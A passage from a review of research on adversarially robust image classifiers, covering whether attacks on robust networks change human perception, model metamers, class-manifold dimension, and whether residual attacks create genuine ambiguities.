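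An early version of the re-evaluation mistakenly allowed perturbations about ten times larger than the stated limit. Fort (2025), who found the bug, documented it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* and put the excess at up to twenty times. The figures above come from the corrected version. Fort also maintained that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when attacks respect the limit, and that such attacks often make sense to people. Both claims are compatible with the corrected results. The defence scores higher than a standard network, which would score about zero, and some of the perturbations that Zhang and colleagues display are clearly interpretable, including one from cat to dog, while others are not.

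The evidence is worse for the hypothesis than for the defence. Attacks on this network looked meaningful, yet nearly nine in ten CIFAR-10 images had an adversarial example within the limit. Zhang and colleagues note that ME-Net, an earlier defence, also had interpretable perturbations but low robustness. Part of the explanation is that the two tests cover different distances, and a network can behave sensibly over long distances but still be brittle over short ones. An unlimited attack from a blank image shows where the gradient leads over a long path, while robust accuracy depends on the worst image within 8 grey levels of a photograph.

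The readability may have come from the way the attack was built rather than from the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also built attacks as sums of perturbations at several resolutions, and found that these looked meaningful when aimed at ordinary pretrained classifiers and at CLIP, which have no special defence. Coarse perturbations change whole regions together, so the search tends to produce shapes rather than noise, whichever network supplies the gradient. Their defended network does something similar internally, since it feeds coarse copies of the image into its first layer. Readable attacks are therefore weaker evidence of robustness when a network's design already favours smooth changes.

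Ganz and colleagues also measured robustness with AutoAttack, which had overstated the multi-scale network's robustness by about 50 points on CIFAR-10. Their networks take one unaltered image, contain no randomness and combine no layers, so they lack the two sources of masking that Zhang and colleagues identified. A similar overestimate is therefore less likely, though only attacks designed for those networks could rule it out.

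## Do attacks on robust networks change what people see?

Most judgements of the images described so far came from researchers who knew the target class. The earliest experiments with viewers who did not know the target class used attacks on standard networks, and these attacks had only a small effect on people.

### Attacks on standard networks

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues built perturbations that fooled ten ImageNet networks at once, because such perturbations are more likely to fool other systems too. They added a first layer to each network that blurred the image towards its edges, as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 grey levels. People can see changes of this size, but they generally still recognize the original class when they have unlimited time.

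The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, then a burst of random high-contrast patterns. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", and the perturbation pushed the image towards the wrong one. For comparison, participants also saw images with the perturbation turned upside down, which keeps its strength and texture but no longer lines up with the image. On two networks outside the set, the upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down ones changed less than 1.5% of predictions.

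People made more errors when the perturbation was upright. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which reports this experiment again as the first of a longer series, puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. The perturbation might have caused these extra errors simply by hiding features such as a cat's whiskers. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added trials in which neither label was right. For example, a participant might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of classes tested, people chose the perturbation's target more than half the time. So the perturbations carried some information about the target class, although the bias was reliable only when people answered quickly.

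Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and said which looked more like a given class. For example, they might see an omelette perturbed towards "cat" next to the same omelette perturbed towards "truck" and say which looked more like a cat. The perturbations came from six networks, and the limit on the change to each pixel value ranged from 2 to 16 grey levels. Across three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants picked the version that the networks favoured in about 53% to 57% of trials.

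Even perturbations limited to 2 grey levels reliably biased people's choices. In the experiment with two different targets, people chose as predicted on 52% of trials at that limit, compared with 85% for a network not used to build the perturbations. People gave different answers about the same pair of images depending on the question, so they were not just picking the cleaner image. The perturbations could bias a choice between two nearly identical images of an omelette without making either look like a cat, and people made few errors when classifying single images, even at a limit of 16 grey levels.

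Structure in a perturbation seemed to strengthen its effect on people. In a further experiment, people compared images perturbed using transformers with images perturbed using convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They reliably judged the transformers' images to be more like the target. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people's preference for an image rose slightly with the number of edges in its perturbation. Perturbations from robust networks have far more visible structure than those from either type of network in this experiment.

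### Attacks on robust networks

Gaziv and colleagues generated perturbations with four versions of ResNet-50. One was trained normally, and the other three were adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The photographs showed nine classes of animal: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. The researchers made one untargeted and eight targeted attacks on each photograph, at budgets from 0.1 to 50.

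They recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds with no masking pattern afterwards. The participant then clicked one of nine labels, with no time limit, and the labels changed places on every trial. A few trials showed only a blue circle or triangle, which nobody paying attention should get wrong. Errors on those trials give an estimate of γ, the rate at which a person answers at random. If p̂ is the observed rate of some response, the corrected rate is

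$$p = \frac{\hat p - \gamma/9}{1-\gamma}$$

The average γ was 4.9%, which would turn an observed 57% into 59%, so the correction matters little. The results below include it.

With untargeted attacks at ε = 30, generated using the network with a training budget of 3, about 90% of responses no longer named the original animal. The supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports that people made errors on about 12% of untouched photographs, and that random noise with the same ℓ2 length raised this only to 13%. Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect at ε = 30.

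The supplement also shows that the effect doesn't depend on a brief glimpse. At a budget of 20, the share of changed responses stayed about the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. In contrast, Elsayed and colleagues' images rarely misled people who could look as long as they wanted.

In the targeted attacks at ε = 30, people named the prescribed class about 60% of the time. Because the perturbations start from clear photographs, the fairer baseline is how often people give a particular wrong label to an untouched photograph, rather than the 11% expected from random guessing among nine labels. People mislabeled 12% of the untouched photographs, so this baseline would be 1.5% if their errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong labels.

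The researchers also blended each photograph with a random photograph of the target class until the change reached the budget. Photographs are typically 130 apart, so a budget of 30 covers less than a quarter of the distance between them. People hardly ever chose the target class for these blends. A perturbation that follows a robust network's gradient therefore changes what people see much more than a step of the same size straight towards a real photograph of the target class.

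To compare the methods, Gaziv and colleagues estimated the smallest budget at which people chose the target more than 10% of the time.

| Source of the perturbation | ℓ2 budget needed |
|---|---|
| Robust network, training budget 3 | 9 |
| Robust network, training budget 10 | 11 |
| Blend with a photograph of the target class | 47 |
| Robust network, training budget 1 | 196 |
| Standard network | not reached |

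The value of 196 must be an extrapolation, since the largest budget tested was 50. The network with a training budget of 3 also disrupted people's responses most efficiently in the untargeted attacks. Srinivas and colleagues found a similar pattern with diffusion models, where gradients looked best at an intermediate level of robustness. But three training budgets are too few to locate a peak, and the difference between 9 and 11 is small. Networks trained under an ℓ∞ limit were significantly less effective than those trained under an ℓ2 limit.

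The targeted effect did not depend much on the kind of starting image. People named the target for 60% of the perturbed ImageNet photographs, 51% of perturbed photographs of the same animals from other sources, 55% of perturbed pictures of any subject from the internet and social media, and 70% of images that started as random noise. The method also worked for nine new animals, including koalas, octopuses and zebras, without a new classifier. Instead, the attack moved the network's internal features for the image towards their average over 60 photographs of the new animal. People chose the intended animal less often than in the main experiment, but still far more often than the others.

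In another test, the attack aimed at two classes at once, such as "frog" and "bird". Ideally, responses would have split evenly between the two labels. The actual splits were uneven, but the pictures often combined recognizable features of both animals in a single figure instead of placing them side by side. Aiming at three classes within the same limit on changes to the image was much harder, and the outcome depended heavily on the starting photograph.

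Perturbations still generally had to be about twice as large to disrupt people at the same rate as a second robust network with the same design and training. Part of this difference may come from the method, because the perturbations were built on a network that is more similar to the second network than to the human visual system. With a better model of human vision, researchers might find smaller perturbations that work on people, so Gaziv and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on human sensitivity.

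### What did the viewers see?

The 90% figure for untargeted attacks doesn't distinguish images that changed class from images that became ambiguous. If every perturbation erased the dog and left nothing recognizable, viewers guessing evenly among the nine labels would still avoid "dog" eight times out of nine, or 89% of the time. The example images do look more recognizable than this scenario implies.

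The targeted attacks are better evidence, because a rate of 60% is far above chance. The perturbations must have added something that people associate with the target. It is harder to tell how much they added, because viewers could not answer "none of these" or "I can't tell". Suppose an image has lost its dog and gained two pointed shapes near the top. A viewer might call it a smudge if asked an open question, but choose "cat" from the list because the shapes look more like ears than fins or claws. A 60% rate could come from clear cats in 60% of the images or from faint hints of a cat in all of them.

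The results for random noise suggest that this is a real problem. Attacks that started from noise had the highest success rate, yet for some classes they often failed to produce convincing pictures. Noise, unlike a photograph of a dog, contains no animal that viewers could choose instead, so a weak hint of the target may be enough for them to choose it.

An earlier dispute concerned the same issue. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that fool standard networks, including patterns that look like television static, and found that people could reliably anticipate the networks' labels. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argued that this agreement was weak and came partly from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features. Agreement fell to near chance when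 they controlled for the choice of images and answers. People seldom agreed with the network when the other answers also shared superficial features with the image.

This criticism applies less strongly to Gaziv and colleagues' experiment. Their nine labels were the same throughout and were all animals, so the target was rarely the only plausible answer. The same photograph of a dog could also be altered to look like any of the eight other animals, so its original colours can't explain people's choices. But unlike Dujmović and colleagues, they did not select the other labels to compete with the target. People would find it harder to choose correctly from colour alone if, for example, they saw a frog-coloured cat and "frog" was one of the options.

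Averages over many images also hide how much viewers agreed about each one. Some images in the analysis had responses from only two people, too few to tell a picture that everyone calls a cat from one that divides people evenly. More responses per image, confidence ratings and an option to reject all the labels would help show whether the attacks change what people see.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, collected many more responses, but used a different kind of image, handwritten digits designed to divide people. A diffusion model drew each digit while one network guided it towards, say, "3" and another towards "7", and 246 people labelled nearly 20,000 of these images. For close to 80% of the images, at least four in five responses named one of the two intended digits, though in many of those cases nearly everyone chose the same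 one. One network's uncertainty about an image barely predicted how divided people would be (rank correlation 0.08), but the correlation rose to 0.74 after further training on people's responses. A network can therefore help to produce images that people read as one of two chosen digits, even when it poorly predicts which images will divide them.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that a perturbation can transfer from a robust network to people even when the two correspond only partly. Successful transfer therefore doesn't show that the network and people divide images into classes in the same way.

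### Is a budget of 30 small?

Gaziv and colleagues call changes of up to 30 "low-norm" because people tolerate random noise of that size. This is a generous standard in a space with 150,528 dimensions. A random change δ spreads its length over all of them, so very little of it falls along any one direction u of length 1:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\langle \delta, u\rangle^2} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} = \frac{30}{388} \approx 0.08$$

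Noise of length 30 typically moves an image by only about 0.08 along u, the direction that turns a particular dog into a cat, while the attack moves it by the full 30. People's tolerance for the noise is therefore almost no guide to their tolerance for the attack, and the researchers did not claim it was. They tested the common assumption that people withstand every change of this size and showed that it is false.

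By other comparisons, 30 is large. It is ten times the training budget of the network that worked best, and it changes each pixel value by about 20 grey levels on average, compared with 2 for the training budget. If concentrated in a patch of 87×87 pixels, about 15% of the image, it could shift every value there by 51 grey levels, enough to draw a clearly visible cat's head. The perturbations in the experiment were plainly visible too. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a brain-imaging study that needed imperceptible changes, used ε = 5 after a pilot experiment showed that this was below the level at which people notice noise. If that is an ℓ2 budget on images of similar size, the changes that altered people's answers most were about six times as large.

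However, perturbation size does not explain why robust networks succeeded where standard ones failed. At the same ℓ2 budget, perturbations from the standard network left people's answers almost unchanged. Elsayed and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32 grey levels per value, so their average change could have exceeded 20 levels, and they had the advantages of ten networks and a very short viewing time. They still raised errors by only a few points, although their ℓ∞ limit ruled out large changes concentrated in one place. Blending in a real photograph of the target also failed at a budget of 30.

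A budget of 30 is small compared with the distance between two photographs, and small for the effect it produces, but large compared with the changes that adversarial training protects against. Even for the best of the networks, which had a training budget of 3, people didn't choose the target more than 10% of the time until the attack budget reached 9. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that perturbations small enough to count as residual attacks on this network change what people see. Testing that directly requires human labels for attacks at the training budget.

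The large perturbations may not actually fool anyone. Elsayed and colleagues kept their perturbations small enough that people with unlimited time would still give the original label, and they counted a different answer under time pressure as a mistake. Gaziv and colleagues describe their perturbations as "wormholes" between categories and liken the human response to a bug in visual processing. But if a photograph has changed so much that it now depicts a cat, "cat" is the right answer. The effect's stability over longer viewing times fits this reading, although 800 milliseconds is still much shorter than an ordinary look at a picture. On this reading, the experiment shows how close a photograph of a dog is to a passable picture of a cat, more than it reveals flaws in vision. It is still a notable success for the robust network, because following its gradient produces that picture.

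### Helping people learn

Perturbations can also push an image towards its own class. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used robust ResNet-50 networks to do this, at first with photographs of 16 familiar kinds of animal. They showed each photograph to 62 people for 17 milliseconds. Accuracy was 75% on untouched photographs and rose with the perturbation budget to 84% at ε = 20. Three standard image-enhancement methods, including the automatic setting in Adobe's Lightroom, produced larger ℓ2 changes on average but did not improve accuracy. The network's score for a photograph's own class also predicted which untouched photographs people would find difficult, better than the best earlier measures did.

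They then tried to teach people unfamiliar classes: four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and healthy versus pre-cancerous colon tissue. Learners saw 128 training images and were told the right answer after each one. Most classes had made-up Greek names so that the names gave no clues. Learners then took a final test, without feedback, on 40 new images that nobody had altered or selected.

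This design avoids much of the trouble with forced choice. Unlike a picture halfway between a dog and a cat, a photograph of a moth has a correct label. Learners who had picked up only a network's quirks from the perturbed images would not get better at labeling ordinary ones.

To enhance a training image, the researchers maximized the score of its true class minus the average score of the other classes:

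$$f_{\text{true}}(x+\delta) - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \neq \text{true}} f_c(x+\delta)$$

where C is the number of classes. Like the loss, this quantity depends only on the differences between scores that decide the classification. (The animal experiment maximized the raw class score instead.) The budget began at 8, or about 5 grey levels per value, and was halved after each group of 16 images until it reached zero for the last two groups. L-WISE combines this with a second method, which starts with photographs that the network scores as easy and gradually admits harder ones.

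L-WISE raised test accuracy from 47% to 60% for moths and from 38% to 47% for skin lesions. Guessing would give 25% on both tasks. The reported gains of 33% to 72% are increases in the margin above chance, which for moths grew from about 22 points to 35. The smallest gain was for colon tissue. Learners with L-WISE also finished the same number of training images in 20% to 23% less time.

Other groups of learners received only part of the method. In the "shuffled" groups, the researchers mixed up the order of the altered or selected training images, so the difficulty no longer rose steadily.

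| Training images | Test accuracy, moths | Test accuracy, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with the enhancement fading | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Easy photographs first | 49% | 44% |
| Easy photographs, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Both methods (L-WISE) | 60% | 47% |

Enhancement alone gave most of the benefit, so people learned something from the perturbations that carried over to real images. However, showing more of the easy photographs worked equally well, and the full method was not significantly more accurate than either. Enhancement may help in the same way as a well-chosen photograph. For example, enhancement enlarged the dark spot on each wing that distinguishes one species of moth. It can also remove distractions, as in a photograph of an antelope where it blurred or nearly erased the buffalo in the background.

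No comparison group was trained with a standard network's perturbations, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the benefit depends on robustness. A large benefit from such perturbations is unlikely, given the earlier finding that they barely affect people. L-WISE is also not an independent replication, because Gaziv and DiCarlo took part in both studies. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) applies the group's approach to recordings of neurons in monkeys instead of people's answers.

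Talbot and colleagues warn against using the method in medical training for now. At large budgets, harmless moles all turned into similar smooth blobs. This highlights a real difference from melanoma, which tends to have irregular borders, but it hides how varied harmless moles are. The images also came mostly from people with pale skin, so pushing a picture towards "melanoma" may push it towards how melanoma looks on pale skin.

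## Do robust networks and people agree about images that are not photographs?

Changing a photograph of a dog by following a robust network's gradient can produce a picture that people call a cat. But the same network might classify a patch of static as a cat with equal confidence. Its accuracy on photographs can't rule this out, because photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images.

Researchers have looked for disagreements between networks and people by changing a photograph as much as possible without changing a network's response, and by starting from noise to find images that a network assigns to a class.

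### Images that look the same to a network

Metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of coloured light, that people can't tell apart because they produce the same response at some stage of the visual system. A model metamer is an image built to produce the same activations as another image at a chosen layer of a neural network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could recognize such images.

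To build one, they recorded the activations A that a photograph produces at the chosen layer. They then started from faint noise on a grey background, with activations A′, and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent for 24,000 steps to reduce

$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so two images that match at one layer also match at every later layer and get the same class. They needn't match at earlier layers. Later layers can't recover information that an earlier one has discarded, so metamers built at deeper layers can differ more from the original photograph.

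If a network discards only what people disregard when they recognize objects, its metamer of a cat photograph should still look like a cat, though not necessarily like the same photograph. Feather and colleagues therefore asked people to name the object. Each of the main image experiments had 20 to 23 participants. They saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. Guessing would be correct about 6% of the time, and people named at least 89% of ordinary photographs correctly.

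Metamers from the early layers of ten standard networks closely resembled the photographs, and people recognized them. Recognition fell layer by layer and was near chance at the last layers, where many of the metamers looked like noise. People's answers to these images showed no reliable pattern. The drop also occurred in networks trained without labels and in networks trained to rely more on shape than on texture. The metamers' activations usually had a correlation close to 1 with those of the photograph, and the researchers discarded metamers that failed a check on the match, so poor matching doesn't explain the drop.

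People found metamers from all five adversarially trained networks significantly easier to recognize than those from standard networks. Training on random perturbations of the same size didn't give this benefit. But people never recognized the late-layer metamers as well as photographs, and the true gap is probably larger than the measured one, because people can beat chance on a 16-way choice even when an image is badly distorted.

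Smoothness accounts for part of the improvement. When Feather and colleagues penalized rough images during the search, a standard network's metamers became easier to recognize, but an adversarially trained network's metamers were still easier.

More robust networks did not reliably have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 networks of all kinds, robustness and recognizability had a rank correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, though a sample this small could miss a moderate relationship. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet with about the same robustness. One blurred its internal signals before reducing their resolution, and the other's first stage was modelled on the primary visual cortex.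 People recognized the first network's metamers much more often, mainly those from the middle layers.

A network can be robust without having recognizable metamers. It can withstand small changes to photographs of dogs and still classify some kinds of static as a dog, and a metamer can be an example of such static.

Other networks mostly failed to recognize the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50, but recognized those of robust networks more often. Standard training therefore seems to leave each network with its own blind spots, some of which adversarial training removes. People might have individual blind spots too, but nobody can build human metamers to check. Feather and colleagues doubt that such blind spots are unavoidable, since changes to training and design reduce them in networks.

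A network could pass the test without being a good model of vision. For example, one that merely copied its input would pass, because its metamers would be copies of the photograph. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (2022) used a stricter test, in which people had to tell images apart instead of naming them. When the images were matched to a robust network's activations, people's performance fell to near chance in far peripheral vision, as it did with images from a texture-based model of peripheral vision. Robust networks may therefore discard some of the same detail as peripheral vision, but this is little evidence of how people recognize an object they are looking at directly.

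### How far can an image change?

A metamer stays as close as possible to the original photograph at the chosen layer. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched instead for images that are as different as possible from the original but still get the same response from a unit later in the network. For example, the unit might be the output for "cup". If a(x) is the representation of image x at the chosen layer and u(x) is the unit's activation, the search has two goals:

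$$\text{maximize } \|a(x) - a(x_{\text{ref}})\|_2 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{minimize } |u(x) - u(x_{\text{ref}})|$$

where x_ref is the original image. The chosen layer can also be the pixels themselves.

The method, called Stretch-and-Squeeze, uses no gradients. A separate generator network turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. In each round, the algorithm produces 50 images, measures the tested network's responses to them and ranks the images on both goals. It then uses the best 30% to guide the next round, for up to 500 rounds. Since it needs only the responses, researchers could eventually use it on neurons in animals.

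They applied the method to a standard ResNet-50 and to a robust one with an ℓ2 training budget of 3. Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects. One test on the robust network started from the image that most excited each unit. The pixel-stretched images were on average 271 away from that image, about twice the typical distance between two photographs. The unit's response to them was similar but not identical, with its activation falling by 34%.

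Twenty-five people saw stretched versions of photographs for 50 milliseconds each and chose among 12 categories. They recognized the robust network's images more often than the standard network's, but the gap narrowed as the stretched layer got deeper. The robust network's images became harder to recognize with depth, while the standard network's were easiest when the stretched layer was deep.

A simpler test would have missed this, because people recognized the images that most strongly activate the robust network's units about as well as they recognized photographs. That result alone would suggest that the network and people agree closely.

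Six other robust networks classified the same stretched images, as well as metamers that Tausani and colleagues made from the same photographs. The networks' average accuracy follows much the same pattern as people's. Guessing would give 8% accuracy.

| Layer used to build the images | Metamers, standard network | Metamers, robust network | Stretched, standard network | Stretched, robust network |
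|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 99% | 99% | 22% | 94% |
| Middle layer | 88% | 99% | 26% | 86% |
| Deep layer | 12% | 99% | 64% | 89% |

The robust network's metamers stayed easy to recognize at every depth, but its stretched images did not. Tausani and colleagues attribute this to metamers staying close to the original photograph, whereas stretching moves the image as far away as possible while preserving the unit's response.

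The deep-layer results for the standard network, 12% and 64%, need more caution. The generator learned from natural images, so it rarely produces the static that gradient descent finds. That may make the stretched images more recognizable whichever network is tested. Feather and colleagues avoided such help in their main experiments because it can hide a network's faults. The 12% may also be too low because these metamers were poor matches. At the deep layer, they were almost as far from the original photographs as other photographs of the same class are.

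Tausani and colleagues conclude that ℓ2 adversarial training fails to make high-level invariances more interpretable, but their results support only a weaker claim. Adversarial training seems to help less with deep-layer changes than with changes to pixels, but it may still help. People found the robust network's images easier at every depth, although the significance test pooled the three depths. Robust observers also scored higher on the robust network's images, with 89% against 64% at the deep layer, while standard observers scored slightly higher there on the standard network's images, with 78% against 72%.

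A network trained under an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 gave a different result. When other ℓ∞-trained networks classified its stretched images, their accuracy stayed near the maximum or rose with depth. Tausani and colleagues think this suggests that ℓ∞ training gives more interpretable results overall. But no people judged these images, and the networks that classified them well had the same kind of training, while standard networks were less accurate. Networks can also agree with each other more than with people. In the nine-animal experiment, perturbations from ℓ∞-trained networks were less effective on people than those from ℓ2-trained ones.

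### What will a network accept as a cat?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from noise instead of photographs. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they set every pixel value to a random level between black and white, then followed the gradient of the class's log-probability until the network's confidence passed 90%. They kept pixel values within the valid range but did not otherwise limit the total change.

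They repeated this up to a million times per class and measured in how many directions the resulting images vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio, computed from the variance λ along each principal direction:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Suppose a set of images varies in three directions. With variances of 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 3²/3 = 3. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 6²/18 = 2, because most of the variance is in one direction. If all the variance is in one direction, the ratio is 1. The ratio is a kind of effective dimension, and it need not be a whole number.

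The dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for photographs of a single class. The participation ratio can overstate the dimension of a curved surface, so Salvatore and colleagues also used a measure based on the distances between neighbouring samples, which gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. By both measures, the network accepts a far wider range of images than the photographs cover. The sampled images looked like static.

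Larger images gave the same result. For a standard ImageNet network, the dimension was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of a class. For CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, it was over 135,000. CLIP's dimension was about the same whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. But even the most robust networks had an average dimension of about 250 over the ten classes, 25 times the figure for photographs. Within each network, the samples looked recognizable only for the classes with the lowest dimensions.

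| Robust accuracy, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | Dimension | Recognizable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | none |
| 43% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | none |
| 60% | 307 and 289 for the recognizable classes | dog, horse |
| 71% | 140, 133 and 80 for the recognizable classes | horse, dog, deer |

The researchers judged these samples themselves, knowing the intended class, so the last column is weaker evidence than an experiment with viewers. On ImageNet, samples from the most robust networks showed textures and parts of objects instead of pure static.

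The network with 43% robust accuracy is about as robust as the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, yet it was over 90% confident about samples that people can't recognize. This is compatible with off-manifold robustness, which concerns small amounts of noise added to photographs, not images that start as noise.

A robust network may reach high confidence before the picture becomes clear to people. That would reconcile these samples with the nine-animal experiment, in which people named the target for 70% of images that had started from noise. The search here stopped as soon as the network's confidence reached 90%, while the attack in that experiment continued until it had used up its budget. That experiment also used larger images and required viewers to choose an animal.

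### What does the dimension show?

The 90% threshold is stricter for robust networks than for standard ones. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about test photographs, but robust networks are only 60% to 70% confident about photographs that they classify correctly. For a robust network, the threshold therefore selects unusual images and probably excludes most real photographs of the class. On CIFAR-10, the search failed to reach 90% confidence for one class in each of two robust networks.

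This may exaggerate the difference between robust and standard networks. A search runs longer in a network that is slow to become confident, so the images have more time to lose their resemblance to the starting noise. If the threshold were matched to each network's usual confidence on photographs, the searches in robust networks would stop earlier, and their dimensions would probably be higher. A fairer threshold would therefore probably not bring robust networks closer to people, but the measured benefit of adversarial training might be smaller.

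The CLIP threshold has a similar problem. It required a similarity of 0.6 between image and text, but photographs that match a simple description typically score about 0.3.

The starting point also affects the dimension. Random noise already varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so if a small change makes the network confident, the samples keep almost all of that variation. The figure of 3,060 therefore largely reflects how close nearly any patch of static is to an image that the network confidently calls a cat, which is a real disagreement with people. As a check, Salvatore and colleagues predicted that searches would travel further when the dimension was lower, and found that they did. This check is less independent than it looks, because a short search can't remove much of the starting noise, so some of the relationship follows from the method.

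A search that favours natural-looking images can give a very different estimate of the dimension. Tausani and colleagues used their generator to make 500 images for each of three stretched layers, all for the "chickadee" unit of a robust ImageNet network. By the neighbour-based measure, the images had a dimension between 10 and 30. The researchers used far fewer samples, which lowers the estimate, and required a high activation instead of 90% confidence. Still, the two results show that the dimension depends on the search method as well as the network.

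Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image. They worked this out for a toy model in which a class is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among images with D pixel values. The difference between two random pixel values has a mean square of 1/6. If the ellipsoid is wide enough to close the gap in all d of its directions, only the other D − d directions contribute to the distance from a random image:

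$$\text{expected squared distance} \approx \frac{D-d}{6}$$

With 3,072 pixel values and a 20-dimensional class, this is about 509, almost the same as the 512 between two random images. In their simulation, the squared distance fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid extended in every direction. (It didn't reach zero because the ellipsoid had a limited width.)

In the toy model, raising the dimension brings the class closer, but not close enough to explain attacks of the usual size. A squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of about 7, while an attack limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can move an image by at most 1.7.

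For real networks, the evidence is a correlation. Nobody trained these 18 networks to have low-dimensional classes, and many of them differ in design and training data as well as in robustness. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without one causing the other. A better test would be to train networks to reduce the dimension and then measure their robust accuracy. Until someone does this, the claim in the study's title that solving adversarial examples requires reducing the dimension remains a hypothesis.

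Reaching 90% confidence is also much harder than fooling a network. For the networks with the lowest dimensions, the searches from noise ended about 24 away from where they began. Searches from photographs ended only slightly closer to their starting points for the one class on which the researchers compared the two. Yet the network with 71% robust accuracy misclassifies 29% of test images under attacks that move them by at most 1.7. An attack only has to raise one wrong class above the right one, which can happen when the network isn't confident about either.

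## Are the attacks that still succeed against robust networks genuine ambiguities?

The most robust network on the public CIFAR-10 leaderboard still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack, although the attack can change each pixel value by only 8 grey levels. Some of these failures may not be real errors, because the attack may have changed a photograph of a dog into an image that no longer shows one.

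An attack that succeeds against a robust network has three possible outcomes. If people still see the dog in the original photograph, the network has made a plain error. Otherwise, the image has either become ambiguous or changed so much that people see a different class, in which case the network's answer may match theirs. Robust accuracy counts all three outcomes as failures because it compares every answer with the original photograph's label.

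### When a small change alters the right answer

Whether a class-changing image exists within the budget depends on people and not on any network. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define the size of the smallest change that gives an image x a new class in people's eyes:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{people see a different class in } x+\delta\}$$

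If the budget is below ε*(x), no attack on x can change the image's true class. Above ε*(x), the budget includes at least one image of a different class, so a network that gives the same answer for every image within the budget must be wrong about at least one of them, but robust accuracy still counts that answer as correct.

They tested this on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, because it was the only dataset on which networks could withstand large changes. For each of 100 test images, a program found the training image of a different digit that matched it most closely after small rotations and shifts, then used that image to alter the original within a fixed limit. One researcher also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered ones. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

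| Largest change to a pixel (black to white = 1) | New label, altered by program | New label, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to withstand changes of up to 0.3. When the program's changes within that limit gave a digit a new label, this network never agreed with people on the label, while an undefended network agreed 33% of the time.

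Another network came with a mathematical proof that it would label 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits the program altered at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the original label, which people often no longer consider right for the altered digits.

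Tramèr and colleagues blame features that are too robust. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 do not disturb it. This count has little to do with what makes a digit an 8, but the test set contains only tidy, centred digits, so a network can rely on the count without losing accuracy on that set.

In a residual attack, the network does the opposite and changes its answer, as perhaps it should. Both cases depend on whether the budget exceeds ε*. The MNIST limits are about ten times the CIFAR-10 limit, so these results don't show that 8 grey levels are enough to change what people see in a photograph. The two earlier findings that Tramèr and colleagues cite for photographs also involved larger limits. In one, a change of 16 grey levels made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. In the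 other, changes of 25 grey levels reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images.

### The distance between classes

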